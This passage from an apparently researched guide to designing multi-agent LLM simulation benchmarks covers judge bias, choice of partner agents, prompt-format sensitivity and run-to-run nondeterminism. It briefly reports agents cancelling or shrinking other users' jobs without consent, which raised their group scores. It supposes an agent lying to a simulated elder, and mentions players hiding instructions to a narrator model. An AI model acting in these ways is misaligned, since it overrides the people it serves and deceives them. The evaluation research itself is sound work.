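| Without goal achievement | 81.0% | 0.95 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the judge and the games put the models in the same order. Their high agreement may partly reflect that the judge could see the results in the transcripts. Scoring goal achievement in a competitive game is almost the same as asking who won. Without that dimension, the judge disagreed with the game almost one time in five, compared with one in two for guessing. Knowing who won may have brought the other six scores closer to the game results too.

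The comparison was easy in other ways too. It left out pairs with equal results, where a judge would have had to find subtler differences. The ten models also differed greatly in ability, which makes them easier to rank correctly than ten similar models.

An open-ended scene, such as two friends making up after a quarrel, may have no winner, and a good reconciliation could leave both friends slightly dissatisfied. The 92.5% therefore shows only that a judge can usually recognise success when it is defined by the rules and stated in the transcript. He and colleagues acknowledge that resolving disagreements and building long-term trust don't fit SocialGym's format. Testing a judge on such scenes would require comparing its judgments with people's, without a final score in the transcript.

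### Judge bias and shared models

He and colleagues list three biases from earlier research on language model judges. A judge may favour a response because of where it appears (position bias), because it is longer (verbosity bias) or because the judge wrote it (self-enhancement bias). In a simulation, verbosity bias could lead the judge to score the elder who makes the longest speech above the one who settles the matter in a sentence.

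Self-enhancement is difficult to identify from a ranking. In EvolvingWorld, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge put Claude Opus 4.6 first for playing characters, with 95 points out of 100, and itself second, with 89. The judge could be favouring its own family, or Opus could simply be the best writer. For running the world, the judge again put Opus first but gave itself only 57.5 points, well behind GPT-5.3's 72.6. That low score doesn't rule out favouritism, because penalties for invalid output may account for much of it. Zong and colleagues also scored with other judge models and collected human ratings, which are more useful for detecting favouritism than the ranking alone.

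SocialGym offers some evidence against favouritism. The judge and four of the ten players were Qwen models. The judge gave Qwen3-32B a slightly lower average score than Gemma3-12B, although Qwen3-32B ranked one place higher in the games. But the judge had less room for favouritism when it could see who had won.

The problem is worse when one model plays, referees and judges. Suppose the focal agent falsely tells the elder that an alliance has no drawbacks for his village. The model playing the elder misses the falsehood, the game master writes that the speech was convincing, and the judge rates the agent's diplomacy highly. If a bad argument fools each of three independent models one time in ten, it will fool all three one time in a thousand. That could rise to as much as one time in ten if a single model fills all three roles and makes the same mistake in each.

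The contest may have had a form of this problem. Smith and colleagues name only one official model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so it probably ran the game master and the reward step as well as the agents. Because every entrant used Gemma, none could gain an advantage from its bias toward its own company's model. But one team's scaffold could still produce the kind of speech that Gemma tends to judge favorably, and do worse with a different model as referee.

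Splitting the work between prompts helps with some mistakes. In *CriticaLLM* (2026), a system for fantasy role-playing, one model runs the story and a separate judge model checks whether the players' input is valid. This makes it harder for players to hide instructions to the narrator in descriptions of their actions. But separate prompts do not remove shared blind spots if the same model answers both. Ryu and colleagues used models from different companies in their simulated household, with Gemma 4 for the language model characters and GPT-5.4-mini for the judge. Using different models is the better default for a benchmark, as long as the choice of models stays the same for every agent under test.

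### Replays, judge swaps and human checks

The simplest check on a game master is to save the state just before an action, submit the same action many times and count the outcomes. If the elder agrees with probability p, two identical agents will get different results with probability

2p(1 − p)

This is 50% when p is 0.5 and still 18% when p is 0.9. Some randomness may be intentional, as with dice, but the designer should know how much there is. A second round of tests can keep the intention the same and change only the wording, as Chen, Shen and colleagues did. Neither kind of test seems to have been published for Concordia's game master.

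If the rules are written in code, a simulation can be replayed exactly. Chen, Ye and colleagues reconstructed 156 saved states from a log without calling a model. Their method also detected all 1,332 errors they deliberately put into the records, as long as they kept a separate copy of the final entry. This protects well against a corrupted log, but it wouldn't detect a bad rule for doorways, which would also replay exactly.

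Swapping the judge is cheap because the transcripts already exist. (Swapping the game master is more expensive, since the story changes and the run has to start again.) *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) used judges from three companies on two tasks that had no single correct answer, with 100 examples of each. It measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

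κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is how often the judges agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.58 on one task and 0.47 on the other. If two judges would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they actually agree 75% of the time. The average of the three judges still ranked responses much as people did. Judges like these may be good enough for averages over many runs, but not for deciding whether one particular elder was persuaded.

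Human checks have to cover the kind of judgement the benchmark needs. *Evaluation Hallucination in Multi-Round Incomplete Information Lateral-Driven Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested model judges on situation puzzles, in which players ask questions to discover a hidden explanation. Four people assessed 183 guesses, and the model's consistency was comparable to theirs. Because each puzzle has a known solution, this result is little evidence of how well a model would judge a quarrel.

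A single agreement figure can also hide a judge's worst mistakes. In the household study by Ryu and colleagues, the judge that read finished logs identified 73 of the 114 cases people labelled as passes, but only 12 of the 144 they labelled as failures. An answer of "insufficient" counted as a miss, which explains much of the shortfall. The judge inside the house identified 87 of the failures. Designers should therefore have people check successes and failures separately, and include cases where the judge gave no verdict.

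Several people should read the same speech and say whether the village elder would agree before anyone compares their answers with a model's. If they are evenly split, a judge has no correct answer to match. It is then better to let the agent playing the elder choose, count its choice in code and treat its character as part of the test.

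## Choosing the other agents in the simulation

The focal agent's score depends partly on the other agents in the simulation, so designers have to choose them as carefully as the rules. For example, if another agent plays a village elder who decides whether to sign a treaty, a trusting elder might sign after one polite speech, while a suspicious one might never sign. Designers also have to decide what they are testing, which could be a group of agents rather than a single one.

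### One agent, a team or a population

A haggling test usually evaluates one merchant. But a firm that builds software with nine agents wants to know how the whole team performs, and it may not learn that from testing one member.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis, and catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, for an average of at least $1,445 per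 patient. The finished program therefore showed which goal the agents had put first.

Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, who could not message each other. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview could therefore lead Sonnet 4.6 by 50 points when working alone and still fall behind it in a team. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a gap measured on one task can't be assumed to hold on others.

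The gap closed when the project manager wrote safety requirements for the whole system and one programmer had the authority to fix any part of it. Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably close it. The model stayed the same throughout, so a team's score reflects both the model and how the team is organised.

In that study the agents shared a goal. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent serves a different person. In one of the paper's four environments, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget for running jobs on a language model, which is too small for everyone. With Claude Opus 5, a single coordinator acting for all the researchers achieved 64% of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate agent, the group achieved 30% if the agents could exchange messages and 7% if they couldn't. Many agents in large teams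 did nothing. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

This comparison changes what each agent sees as well as the number of agents. The coordinator sees every request, while each team member starts with only its own user's. In another environment, agents place a group food order or booking, and one user has a special request. The agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had it in view when ordering in only 47–67% of cases, depending on the model. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these cases, compared with 46% in reruns without it. Part of the difference between a team and a coordinator therefore came from agents acting before they had read their messages.

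Teams can also do better. In a simulated clinic, improved instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The result is specific to one arrangement of agents, messages and instructions, so a benchmark has to describe the whole arrangement.

A group score can also hide how the group achieved it. When sharing the budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. (A language model judged whether the other agent had consented, and nobody checked its judgements against people's.)

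The unit can also be a whole population. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between two services, A and B, or waited. A group completed all eight possible jobs if it sent at least six requests to A and at least two to B. In one condition all nine agents received the same number, and in another each received its own. Two of the models chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups' results differed markedly, which testing the agents one at a time would have missed. Agents that react to the same number in the same way crowd onto one service, while different numbers spread them out.

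*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a similar effect in traffic, where agents running on the same model all reacted alike to a shared warning, which left the whole group worse off. The study recommends testing populations and reporting results separately for each type of participant. In one condition that mixed people and agents, people averaged 44 minutes and agents 80, a difference that an overall average would hide.

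### Scripts, models, rivals and copies

The most predictable partner is a script, a piece of code that follows fixed rules. AvalonBench, a benchmark based on a game of hidden roles, uses such bots. Every candidate faces the same rules, and the bots cost almost nothing to run. But a scripted player may be a poor substitute for a competent one. In *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026), agents trained to play the card game Exploding Kittens beat a handwritten bot more often than they beat an opponent that chose its moves at random, and so did two language models.

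Simple scripts can't hold an open-ended conversation, so some benchmarks make every candidate play against the same language model. According to a comparison by He and colleagues, MAgIC uses GPT-4 for this and LLMArena uses GPT-3.5. However, a candidate may do well partly because it happens to suit the model it plays against.

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, measured how much this matters on a simulated social network. Each agent had a persona taken from Moltbook, a real network for AI agents, and ran on one of five open models. The researchers rotated the models, so that the same persona ran on different models in different simulations. They then compared the comments that agents on model X left for agents on model Y with what random mixing would produce:

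H(X→Y) = observed share of comments / expected share − 1

An H of 0.4 means 40% more comments than expected by chance. Agents on gpt-oss-20b received more comments than chance from all five models, with an average H of 0.39. Agents on Magistral-Small received fewer than chance from every model that encountered them. The same persona received 11.5 comments per post when it ran on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 when it ran on Magistral-Small.

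The other model in the simulation also mattered. In simulations with two models, an agent's own model explained 10.2% of the variation in comments per post, while the identities of both models together explained 27.8%.

In simulations with four models, an agent's own model explained 31.7%. Roytburg and Ippolito suggest that model effects grow with the number of models, but the choice of models may be part of the reason. Every four-model simulation included both the most and least popular models, but only one of the ten possible pairs did. The estimate of how much an agent's model matters also depends on which other models are present. When one model at a time was left out, the two-model figure ranged from 2.3% to 25.2%.

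Agents running on gpt-oss-20b commented on each other's posts 44% more often than expected by chance, and on posts by Magistral agents 34% less often. If a benchmark used gpt-oss-20b for the whole background population, candidates might score higher for having a style that this model tends to respond to. However, comments don't measure skill, and the five models were fairly small.

In cross-play, the candidate models play each other, so the results don't depend on a single partner. SocialGym uses cross-play and never has a model play against itself. In two-player games, every pair of models meets equally often. In games with two teams, one model fills all the seats on a team, so the benchmark tests teams of copies. When everyone plays for themselves, each seat goes to a different model.

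This schedule keeps a model from being assigned an easy set of opponents, but a model's results still depend on which others enter. If five new models that never accept a low offer join, a tough negotiator's results may fall even though it plays exactly as before.

In mirror-play, an agent meets copies of itself. This suits some uses, such as when two companies buy the same negotiating assistant and it represents both sides of a deal. Mirror-play can also test a game instead of a player. *RuleSmith* (2026) has language models play both sides of a small strategy game and adjusts 12 numerical rules until each side wins about half the time. The paper defines balance only for a specified population of players, so a game that is fair for one model may favour one side when another model plays.

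Mirror-play is a weak test of whether an agent can deal with strangers. Suppose an agent always goes to the first pub on a list. Its copies will meet there every time without needing to talk, but it will miss the other agents if they have agreed on the second pub.

### Residents and visitors

The Concordia Contest combined these types of partner by using two roles. In the resident role, copies of the agent formed the majority, while in the visitor role, background players outnumbered it. Smith and colleagues took the idea from evolutionary game theory, which studies whether a common strategy can survive when a few individuals start behaving differently.

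A resident scenario tests whether the focal agent's copies can keep cooperating without being exploited if the minority is uncooperative, and whether cooperation remains stable if the minority is cooperative. A visitor among cooperative players has to learn the local customs and adapt to them, even if its own way of cooperating would work just as well.

These roles can favour opposite habits. In a group of five, four residents that always choose the first pub will end up together, but a visitor with the same habit will miss the residents if they meet elsewhere. An agent that waits to see where everyone goes is a good visitor, but four residents that do this may wait all evening.

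An average over both roles could give these two agents the same score. The contest's rankings combine the roles, although Smith and colleagues include the role as a factor when they analyse the scores. A separate ranking for each role would help a reader who knows which situation an agent will be in.

Some teams also built agents that look for copies of themselves, because an agent in the resident role that finds its copies has a safe group to cooperate with. This skill is of little use to a user whose agent will mostly meet other companies' agents.

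### How the mix of partners changes the order

Suppose agent A scores 0.80 with cooperators and 0.20 with defectors, while agent B scores 0.55 and 0.50. If q is the share of cooperators among their partners, their average scores are

A: 0.80q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.20 + 0.60q

B: 0.55q + 0.50(1 − q) = 0.50 + 0.05q

A leads when 0.55q is greater than 0.30, so more than about 54.5% of the partners must be cooperators. With five cooperators and five defectors, B wins by 0.525 to 0.50. If the designers replace one defector with a cooperator, A wins by 0.56 to 0.53, even though A and B are the same agents as before.

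More runs would not resolve this, because each result is correct for its own mix. The designers could match the mix to the setting where people will use the agent, but they rarely know that setting. Publishing all four scores is better, because a user who expects mostly cooperative partners can choose A, and one who can't accept a score of 0.20 can choose B. The ranking stays the same for every mix only if one agent scores higher with every type of partner.

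The contest's designers made the same kind of choice when they added some uncooperative players to the evaluation, and a different proportion of these players could have changed the ranking.

### The reversal in the contest's final

The contest also changed the type of partner between its two rounds. In the main evaluation, all the submissions played with background players written by the designers, while in the final the leading agents played with each other. Smith and colleagues call the finalists both a "top five" and a "top six". Their tables for the final list the five highest-rated submissions plus the "rational agent", a baseline that came 16th in the main evaluation.

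The ratings below use Elo, a system from chess that rates each agent relative to the others in its pool. The two rounds had different pools, so a rating of 1588 in one can't be compared directly with 1433 in the other. The last two columns therefore show each agent's lead over the baseline.

| Agent | Main evaluation | Final | Lead in main evaluation | Lead in final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 | 111 | −26 |
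| fluffy_fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 | 100 | 79 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 1476 | 89 | 17 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 | 87 | 102 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 | 85 | 74 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 | – | – |

MegaMind went from first place to last, while the agent that had come fourth won the final. Three of the five submissions kept most of their lead over the baseline or increased it.

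MegaMind's last place in the final depends on the rating method. Under three other ranking rules, all based on voting, it came fourth, ahead of both SSCT_super_agent and the baseline. Under the same three rules, it had come first or joint first in the main evaluation. The evidence that it fell from the top is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did worse than the baseline.

MegaMind's design is one possible explanation. Its developers gave it several "expert" personalities, and it chose the one that seemed best against its opponents based on their observed behaviour. This should work well against background players written to be naive altruists or stubborn bargainers, because they keep behaving the same way. Another finalist may change its behaviour in response, so the chosen personality may soon stop being the best one. The eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground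 between the other agents while considering its own expected profit, an approach that may depend less on identifying an opponent's type. Nobody has tested this explanation, but researchers could start by checking which personalities MegaMind chose in each round and how often it switched.

The main alternative explanation is luck. Only 26 points separated the five submissions in the main evaluation, and the highest of 25 noisy scores is probably due partly to luck. The tables don't include margins of error for the ratings in either round.

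*ALPHA-KITTEN* reports a similar reversal, based on far more games. Ananda Kumar trained agents with five recipes, one of which made them practise more often against fixed opponents instead of earlier versions of themselves. Agents trained with this recipe did best against all four outside opponents: a random player, a handwritten bot and two language models. But in a playoff of 380,000 games among the 20 best agents, the three trained with this recipe finished 16th, 17th and 20th.

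Across all 20 agents, rank in the playoff had almost no correlation with rank against the language models (−0.12). There were too many games for luck in play to explain the three poor finishes, but luck in training might explain them, since all three entrants were saved versions from a single training run.

### Why SocialGym's ratings moved so little

He et al. checked how much SocialGym's ratings depend on the choice of opponents. The ratings moved by 8 Elo points on average across opponent groups. A gain of 8 points would raise a player's expected share of wins against an equal opponent from 50% to about 51%.

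This doesn't contradict the contest's result. In SocialGym, the opponents always came from the same ten models, and all of them were trying to win. The contest made a larger change when it replaced designer-written partners with rival entrants.

SocialGym's candidates also differed much more in ability than the contest's. Their ratings in the hidden-role games alone ran from 857 to 1139, so a shift of 8 points hardly matters. In the contest's main evaluation, only 4 points separated third place from fifth, so the same shift could have reordered them. The contest's agents all ran on one small model and differed only in their scaffolds, so the choice of other agents could more easily change their order.

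The gap in ability looks like a better explanation for SocialGym's stable ratings than the type of game. SocialGym's ratings cover competitive games, in which a strong player should beat everyone, while the contest required cooperation. But Exploding Kittens is purely competitive, and its rankings still changed with the opponents. Among the top 20 agents there, 15% of all possible trios beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. These agents were close in strength, like the contest's finalists.

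The shift could also be larger than the 8-point average for a particular model or game. Roles made a large difference. In Resistance, a game in which hidden spies sabotage a team's missions, GPT-5-mini had a rating of 1296 when looking for spies and 1076 when playing a spy.

A stricter version of this check would compare only models with similar overall ratings and include partners that weren't in the tournament, such as scripted cooperators or models from other companies. If the ranking stayed the same, a user would have some reason to expect it to hold with other new partners.

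## Holding conditions fixed between runs and over time

Two agents can face the same background players and still be tested under different conditions. One may be allowed to call its model ten times per turn and the other only twice, or a company may update the judge's model between the two evaluations. Designers have to decide what they are comparing and keep everything else the same.

### What has to match before comparing two scores

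| Condition | How a difference can distort the comparison |
|---|---|
| Model version | The provider puts a new model behind an old name |
| Scaffold | One agent has a planning step that the other lacks |
| Prompts and personas | The same instructions in another layout lead to different choices |
| Message format | The code can't read one agent's offers and treats them as refusals |
| Memory | One agent sees the whole conversation, the other only the last few turns |
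| Turn order | The agent that speaks first sets the price that others react to |
| Call and token budgets | One agent can deliberate for longer or write longer speeches |
| Sampling settings | One agent's replies vary more from run to run |
| Game master and judge | One agent faces a more lenient referee |
| Tuning | One team has spent weeks improving its prompt, the other uses a default |

Only the thing under test should vary between runs. A comparison of scaffolds needs the same model throughout, and a comparison of models needs the same scaffold. Someone choosing between two finished products can let both differ, but then the score measures each product as a whole. Mismatches are easy to overlook. For example, a study of a simulated hotel market, discussed later, has a mismatch in the format of its offers.

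The scaffold alone can make a large difference to a model's results. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, had language models play ten strategy board games. In one experiment, Qwen3.8-Max played Splendor with two different scaffolds, against the same opponents and from the same starting positions and seat at the table. It finished ahead of 33.3% of its opponents with OpenCode and 91.7% with Qwen Code.

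All six pairs of matches favoured Qwen Code. But this was one of four combinations of model and game tested, and after correction for the four comparisons the p-value was 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the result as a reason to repeat the experiment. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash, gained only 8.3 percentage points from the same change of scaffold in the same game.

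Tuning can also change a model's score. In *MEMO*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) let GPT-4o-mini revise its prompt and store lessons over 2,000 practice games per task. Its average win rate across five games rose from 25.1% to 49.5%, although the model itself stayed the same. A benchmark that gives one model a tuned prompt and another a default one is partly measuring the tuning.

### One model for every entry in the contest

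The Concordia Contest removed one of these differences by running every entry on Gemma 2, so teams submitted only scaffolds. The organisers also limited model calls and the length of inputs and outputs. Smith and colleagues considered Llama and Mistral models but chose Gemma because it performed best for its cost.

This rule kept richer teams from buying a better model. It also removed model capability as a confounder, so any difference in scores between two entries had to come from their scaffolds or chance.

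Under this rule, the contest does not show how the same scaffolds would rank on another model. Making the model calculate its profit before every offer might help Gemma a lot but be unnecessary for a stronger model. Long instructions might confuse Gemma but help a larger model. Smith and colleagues report that the model sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, and they attribute many failures, such as losing track of the task, to its limitations. The contest's average score therefore depends partly on Gemma's abilities.

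The board games offer some evidence that scaffolds don't help all models equally. Across Splendor and 7 Wonders, DeepSeek's V4 Flash did better than Qwen3.8-Flash when both used OpenCode (58.3% against 33.3%), but slightly worse when both used Qwen Code (58.3% against 63.9%). The uncertainty was large, so this reversal could be due to chance.

A full answer would require running all 25 submissions on several models. A smaller check would be to rerun the six finalists on two more models, which adds only 12 combinations. The background players, game master and reward model should stay on their original model in these runs, because otherwise the test would change along with the agents.

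Using the same model for every scaffold is a good rule for a contest between scaffolds, but a benchmark needs at least one more model to support conclusions about scaffolds in general.

### How the layout of a persona changed cooperation

Even when every agent gets the same prompt, the result can depend heavily on which prompt it is. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players received 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 5 and the cooperator received 0.

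The researchers gave the agents a persona describing a strategic player who tries to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in its opponent. They wrote this persona as plain prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran each condition 30 times. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

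A fuller study followed in October. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, put GPT-5.2's cooperation at 98.2% with prose and 23.0% with the list. They also report what happened with the table:

| Model | Change from prose to list (percentage points) | Change from prose to table (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
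| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

DeepSeek seems unaffected by the list but reacts somewhat to the table. GPT-5.2 shows the opposite pattern. If a benchmark comparing these two models switched from prose to the list, the gap between their cooperation rates would change by about 74 points, even though both models received identical instructions each time.

The three personas differ slightly in wording, but this can't be the main reason cooperation varied between them. The prose says to gain an advantage "while staying competitive", whereas the list has a separate instruction to "Stay strategic and competitive", which might encourage defection. But the table contains the same four instructions as the list, word for word, and adds only labels such as "Goal" and "Style". GPT-5.2 still cooperated 74 points more often with the table than with the list.

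Tests against simple opponents would have pointed to the wrong format as the more cooperative one. Each agent also played four scripts, including one that always cooperates. Against that script, an agent earns 3 points per round by cooperating and 5 by defecting. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with prose, so it must have defected in nearly every round with the table and cooperated in nearly every round with prose. Yet two copies of GPT-5.2 that were both given the table cooperated with each other about 97% of the time.

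Averaged over the four scripts, switching from prose to the table changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 58.9 points, and switching to the list changed it by 27.1. A designer who tested prompts only against scripts would have worried most about the table. However, the agent was told in scripted matches that its opponent followed a fixed policy, and in matches between models that its opponent was a model with the same prompt framing. This difference may explain some of the contrast between the two kinds of match.

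Other changes to the prompt had smaller effects. Describing defection as exploiting the other person raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points. Changing how the agent saw the history of the game moved cooperation by at most 6.2 points.

If the code still couldn't read a reply after one retry, it counted the reply as defection. This keeps the game going, but a model that is bad at following the required format would look selfish. Ye and colleagues recorded which replies were unreadable, so anyone with the data can check how often this happened. A benchmark should publish each agent's rate of unreadable replies next to its score.

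### The echo chamber and the audit

Both papers also simulate a social network in which 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation interact for 15 rounds. An active agent can post, repost, reply or do nothing, and sees only recent posts by its neighbours in the network. The researchers then measure how often agents interact with others on their own side.

In Ye and colleagues' May paper, the starting network affected how often agents interacted within their own group. When links between like-minded agents were only slightly more common than chance, 46.2% of interactions stayed within a group. With a few more such links, the share was 54.2%, so the same simulation could support opposite conclusions about whether agents mostly talk to their own side. Giving the best-connected positions to supporters of regulation instead of opponents raised the share from 69.0% to 75.9%, so the echo chamber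 was present in both cases but stronger with supporters in those positions.

The two papers report different effects for some minor settings, even with the same model, which shows that the result of a single sensitivity check can fail to repeat. In May, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five raised assortativity, a measure of like-minded interaction, from 0.247 to 0.277, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In October, the number of posts changed assortativity by only 0.001, and more frequent activity raised it by 0.068. The papers use different statistical tests, but that doesn't explain why the estimated effect of the longer feed almost disappeared.

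The October study also rewrote the agents' profiles from bullets to prose. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action in both formats 99.7% of the time, but the same person to interact with only 55.1% of the time. Two runs with identical profiles would also differ somewhat by chance, so the 55.1% can't be interpreted without knowing how often those runs would agree. The 0.194 drop in average assortativity with prose profiles is better evidence that the format matters.

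Ye and colleagues turned these experiments into a checklist called TRAILS. It separates changes to the simulated world, such as the network or the number of agents, from changes to how the same world appears in the prompt, such as layout, labels and the order of instructions. An accompanying audit card has five steps:

1. State the claim and what would count as preserving it.
2. Decide which changes matter to the claim and which should be irrelevant.
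3. Choose the changes, the models and the number of runs before seeing results.
4. Report how much the outcome moved.
5. Limit the claim to the conditions in which it held.

Each claim is rated "robust", "scope-limited", "implementation-sensitive" or "inconclusive". The claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably was rated implementation-sensitive because bullet points affected the result when they shouldn't have. The claim that the network produces an echo chamber was rated inconclusive because the researchers hadn't set a threshold for what counts as one.

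TRAILS is meant for simulations of human society and excludes systems built for evaluation, but it still suits benchmarks used to claim that agent A ranks above agent B. A new mix of partners may legitimately reverse that ranking, as the previous section showed, but if replacing bullets with prose reverses it, the benchmark hasn't established which agent is better.

No team has the resources to test every item on the list. The paper recommends choosing the changes most relevant to the claim, trying several versions of each and including more than one family of models. For a ranking of negotiators, trying two or three layouts is better than guessing which one is neutral.

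### Five poker prompts and six models

Xie and colleagues tested rankings directly in an appendix to their March paper. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, played a tournament of Kuhn poker, a form of poker with a three-card deck. The researchers repeated the tournament using five prompts with the same rules but different themes: a gladiator's arena, a technical system, a temple, a friendly game night and a spy mission.

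They compared each pair of leaderboards with Kendall's tau, which without ties is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of models that both leaderboards put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Six models make 15 pairs. If two leaderboards disagree about five of them, tau is (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33. It is 1 for identical rankings and negative if more than half the pairs are reversed. The values varied widely, and pairs of models often changed places.

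The paper calls the prompts "nearly equivalent", which is true of the rules but not of the tone. The gladiator prompt includes the phrase "RUTHLESS tactical brilliance", while the friendly one has "no pressure". A model could reasonably bet more aggressively under the gladiator prompt. Each game lasted only three rounds, so luck may also have contributed to the reshuffling, and the appendix doesn't compare two tournaments played with the same prompt. The experiment shows that a leaderboard from one prompt is fragile, but not how much of the reshuffling the wording caused.

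The practical way to handle prompt wording is to write several reasonable versions of each prompt before testing, run every agent on all of them and publish the results for each version. If agent A beats agent B on all the versions, the wording hardly matters to the comparison. If A wins on three of five and loses on the other two, the most useful finding is that the result depends on the wording, and an average would hide that.

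### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical runs

Keeping the prompt fixed doesn't guarantee the same reply. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the temperature setting controls how much chance affects each choice. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so repeating a prompt should produce the same answer. But *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at this setting GPT-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B under a tenth of the time.

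Part of the cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 equals 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) equals 0, because −10²⁰ + 1 is rounded to −10²⁰.

Rounding makes a program's results vary only if the order of addition changes. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason that repeated requests get different answers. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the lab explains that the number of requests on the server varies and that the problem isn't specific to graphics chips. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the computation can be deterministic for a given batch and still give different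 results in different batches.

The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. A seller might then write "I could accept" instead of "I accept", and the buyer would reply to a different message. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that language model judges have the same problem, so even a saved transcript may not get the same score twice.

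Caching is a separate source of variation. To save work, a server can reuse its earlier calculations for the beginning of a prompt. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how this reuse changes outputs, sending requests one at a time to rule out effects from other users. It also cites an earlier finding that benchmark scores shifted by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed. Caching is especially relevant to simulations because an agent's prompt often begins with the same persona and history on every turn.

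Fixing the seed, the number that starts a sequence of random draws, doesn't guarantee identical outputs. OpenAI's guide says that a fixed seed gives "mostly deterministic" outputs. It also describes a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the current combination of model weights and server configuration. Microsoft's documentation warns that outputs can vary even if both the seed and the fingerprint match. According to a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, one of the company's newer interfaces has no seed setting.

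Designers can still fix the seed for everything ordinary code determines, such as which cards players receive or who speaks first. This gives two agents the same starting conditions, though their conversations may differ.

Small differences add up over a simulation. If each model call has probability d of producing a different reply, and the calls are independent, the probability that a run of n calls repeats exactly is

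(1 − d)ⁿ

If d, the chance that a repeated call returns different text, is 1%, a 20-call conversation repeats exactly about 82% of the time, compared with 12% if d is 10%. Many of the changed replies will mean the same as the originals, so outcomes will differ less often than the text does.

Teams that run an open model on their own machines can use specialised software, described in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), that produces bit-for-bit identical outputs even when batches change. When a model is available only through a company's servers, the best option is to save every request and reply, so that researchers can inspect a run later, although they cannot generate it again.

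Exact repetition is mainly useful for finding bugs. A ranking needs stable averages from repeated runs, which should normally use the same temperature as in practice. At temperatures above zero, numerical noise adds to the randomness of sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this noise mattered most for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all for those near 0 or 1. Runs are more likely to diverge when agents write longer messages, because each token is another chance for a difference to appear.

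### Comparing scores from different months

The model behind a name may change. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Changelog* that the name "chat-latest" now referred to a new version and that it would update the name regularly. Benchmark runs under that name on 23 and 25 November would have tested different models. *Stochastic CHAOS* warns that providers may also replace a model without announcing it. Researchers should request a dated version wherever one exists.

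Companies also retire models and tools. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI gave users six months' notice before the removal of older image models on 1 December 2026. It scheduled Agent Builder, a tool for making agents, to shut down on 30 November 2026. A scaffold that relies on such a tool can stop working even if its model is still available.

The contest is easier to repeat because anyone can keep a copy of Gemma 2, and Smith and colleagues released the submitted agents along with the code. Someone could rerun the 2024 entries today and add new ones, as long as the original agents still used Gemma 2.

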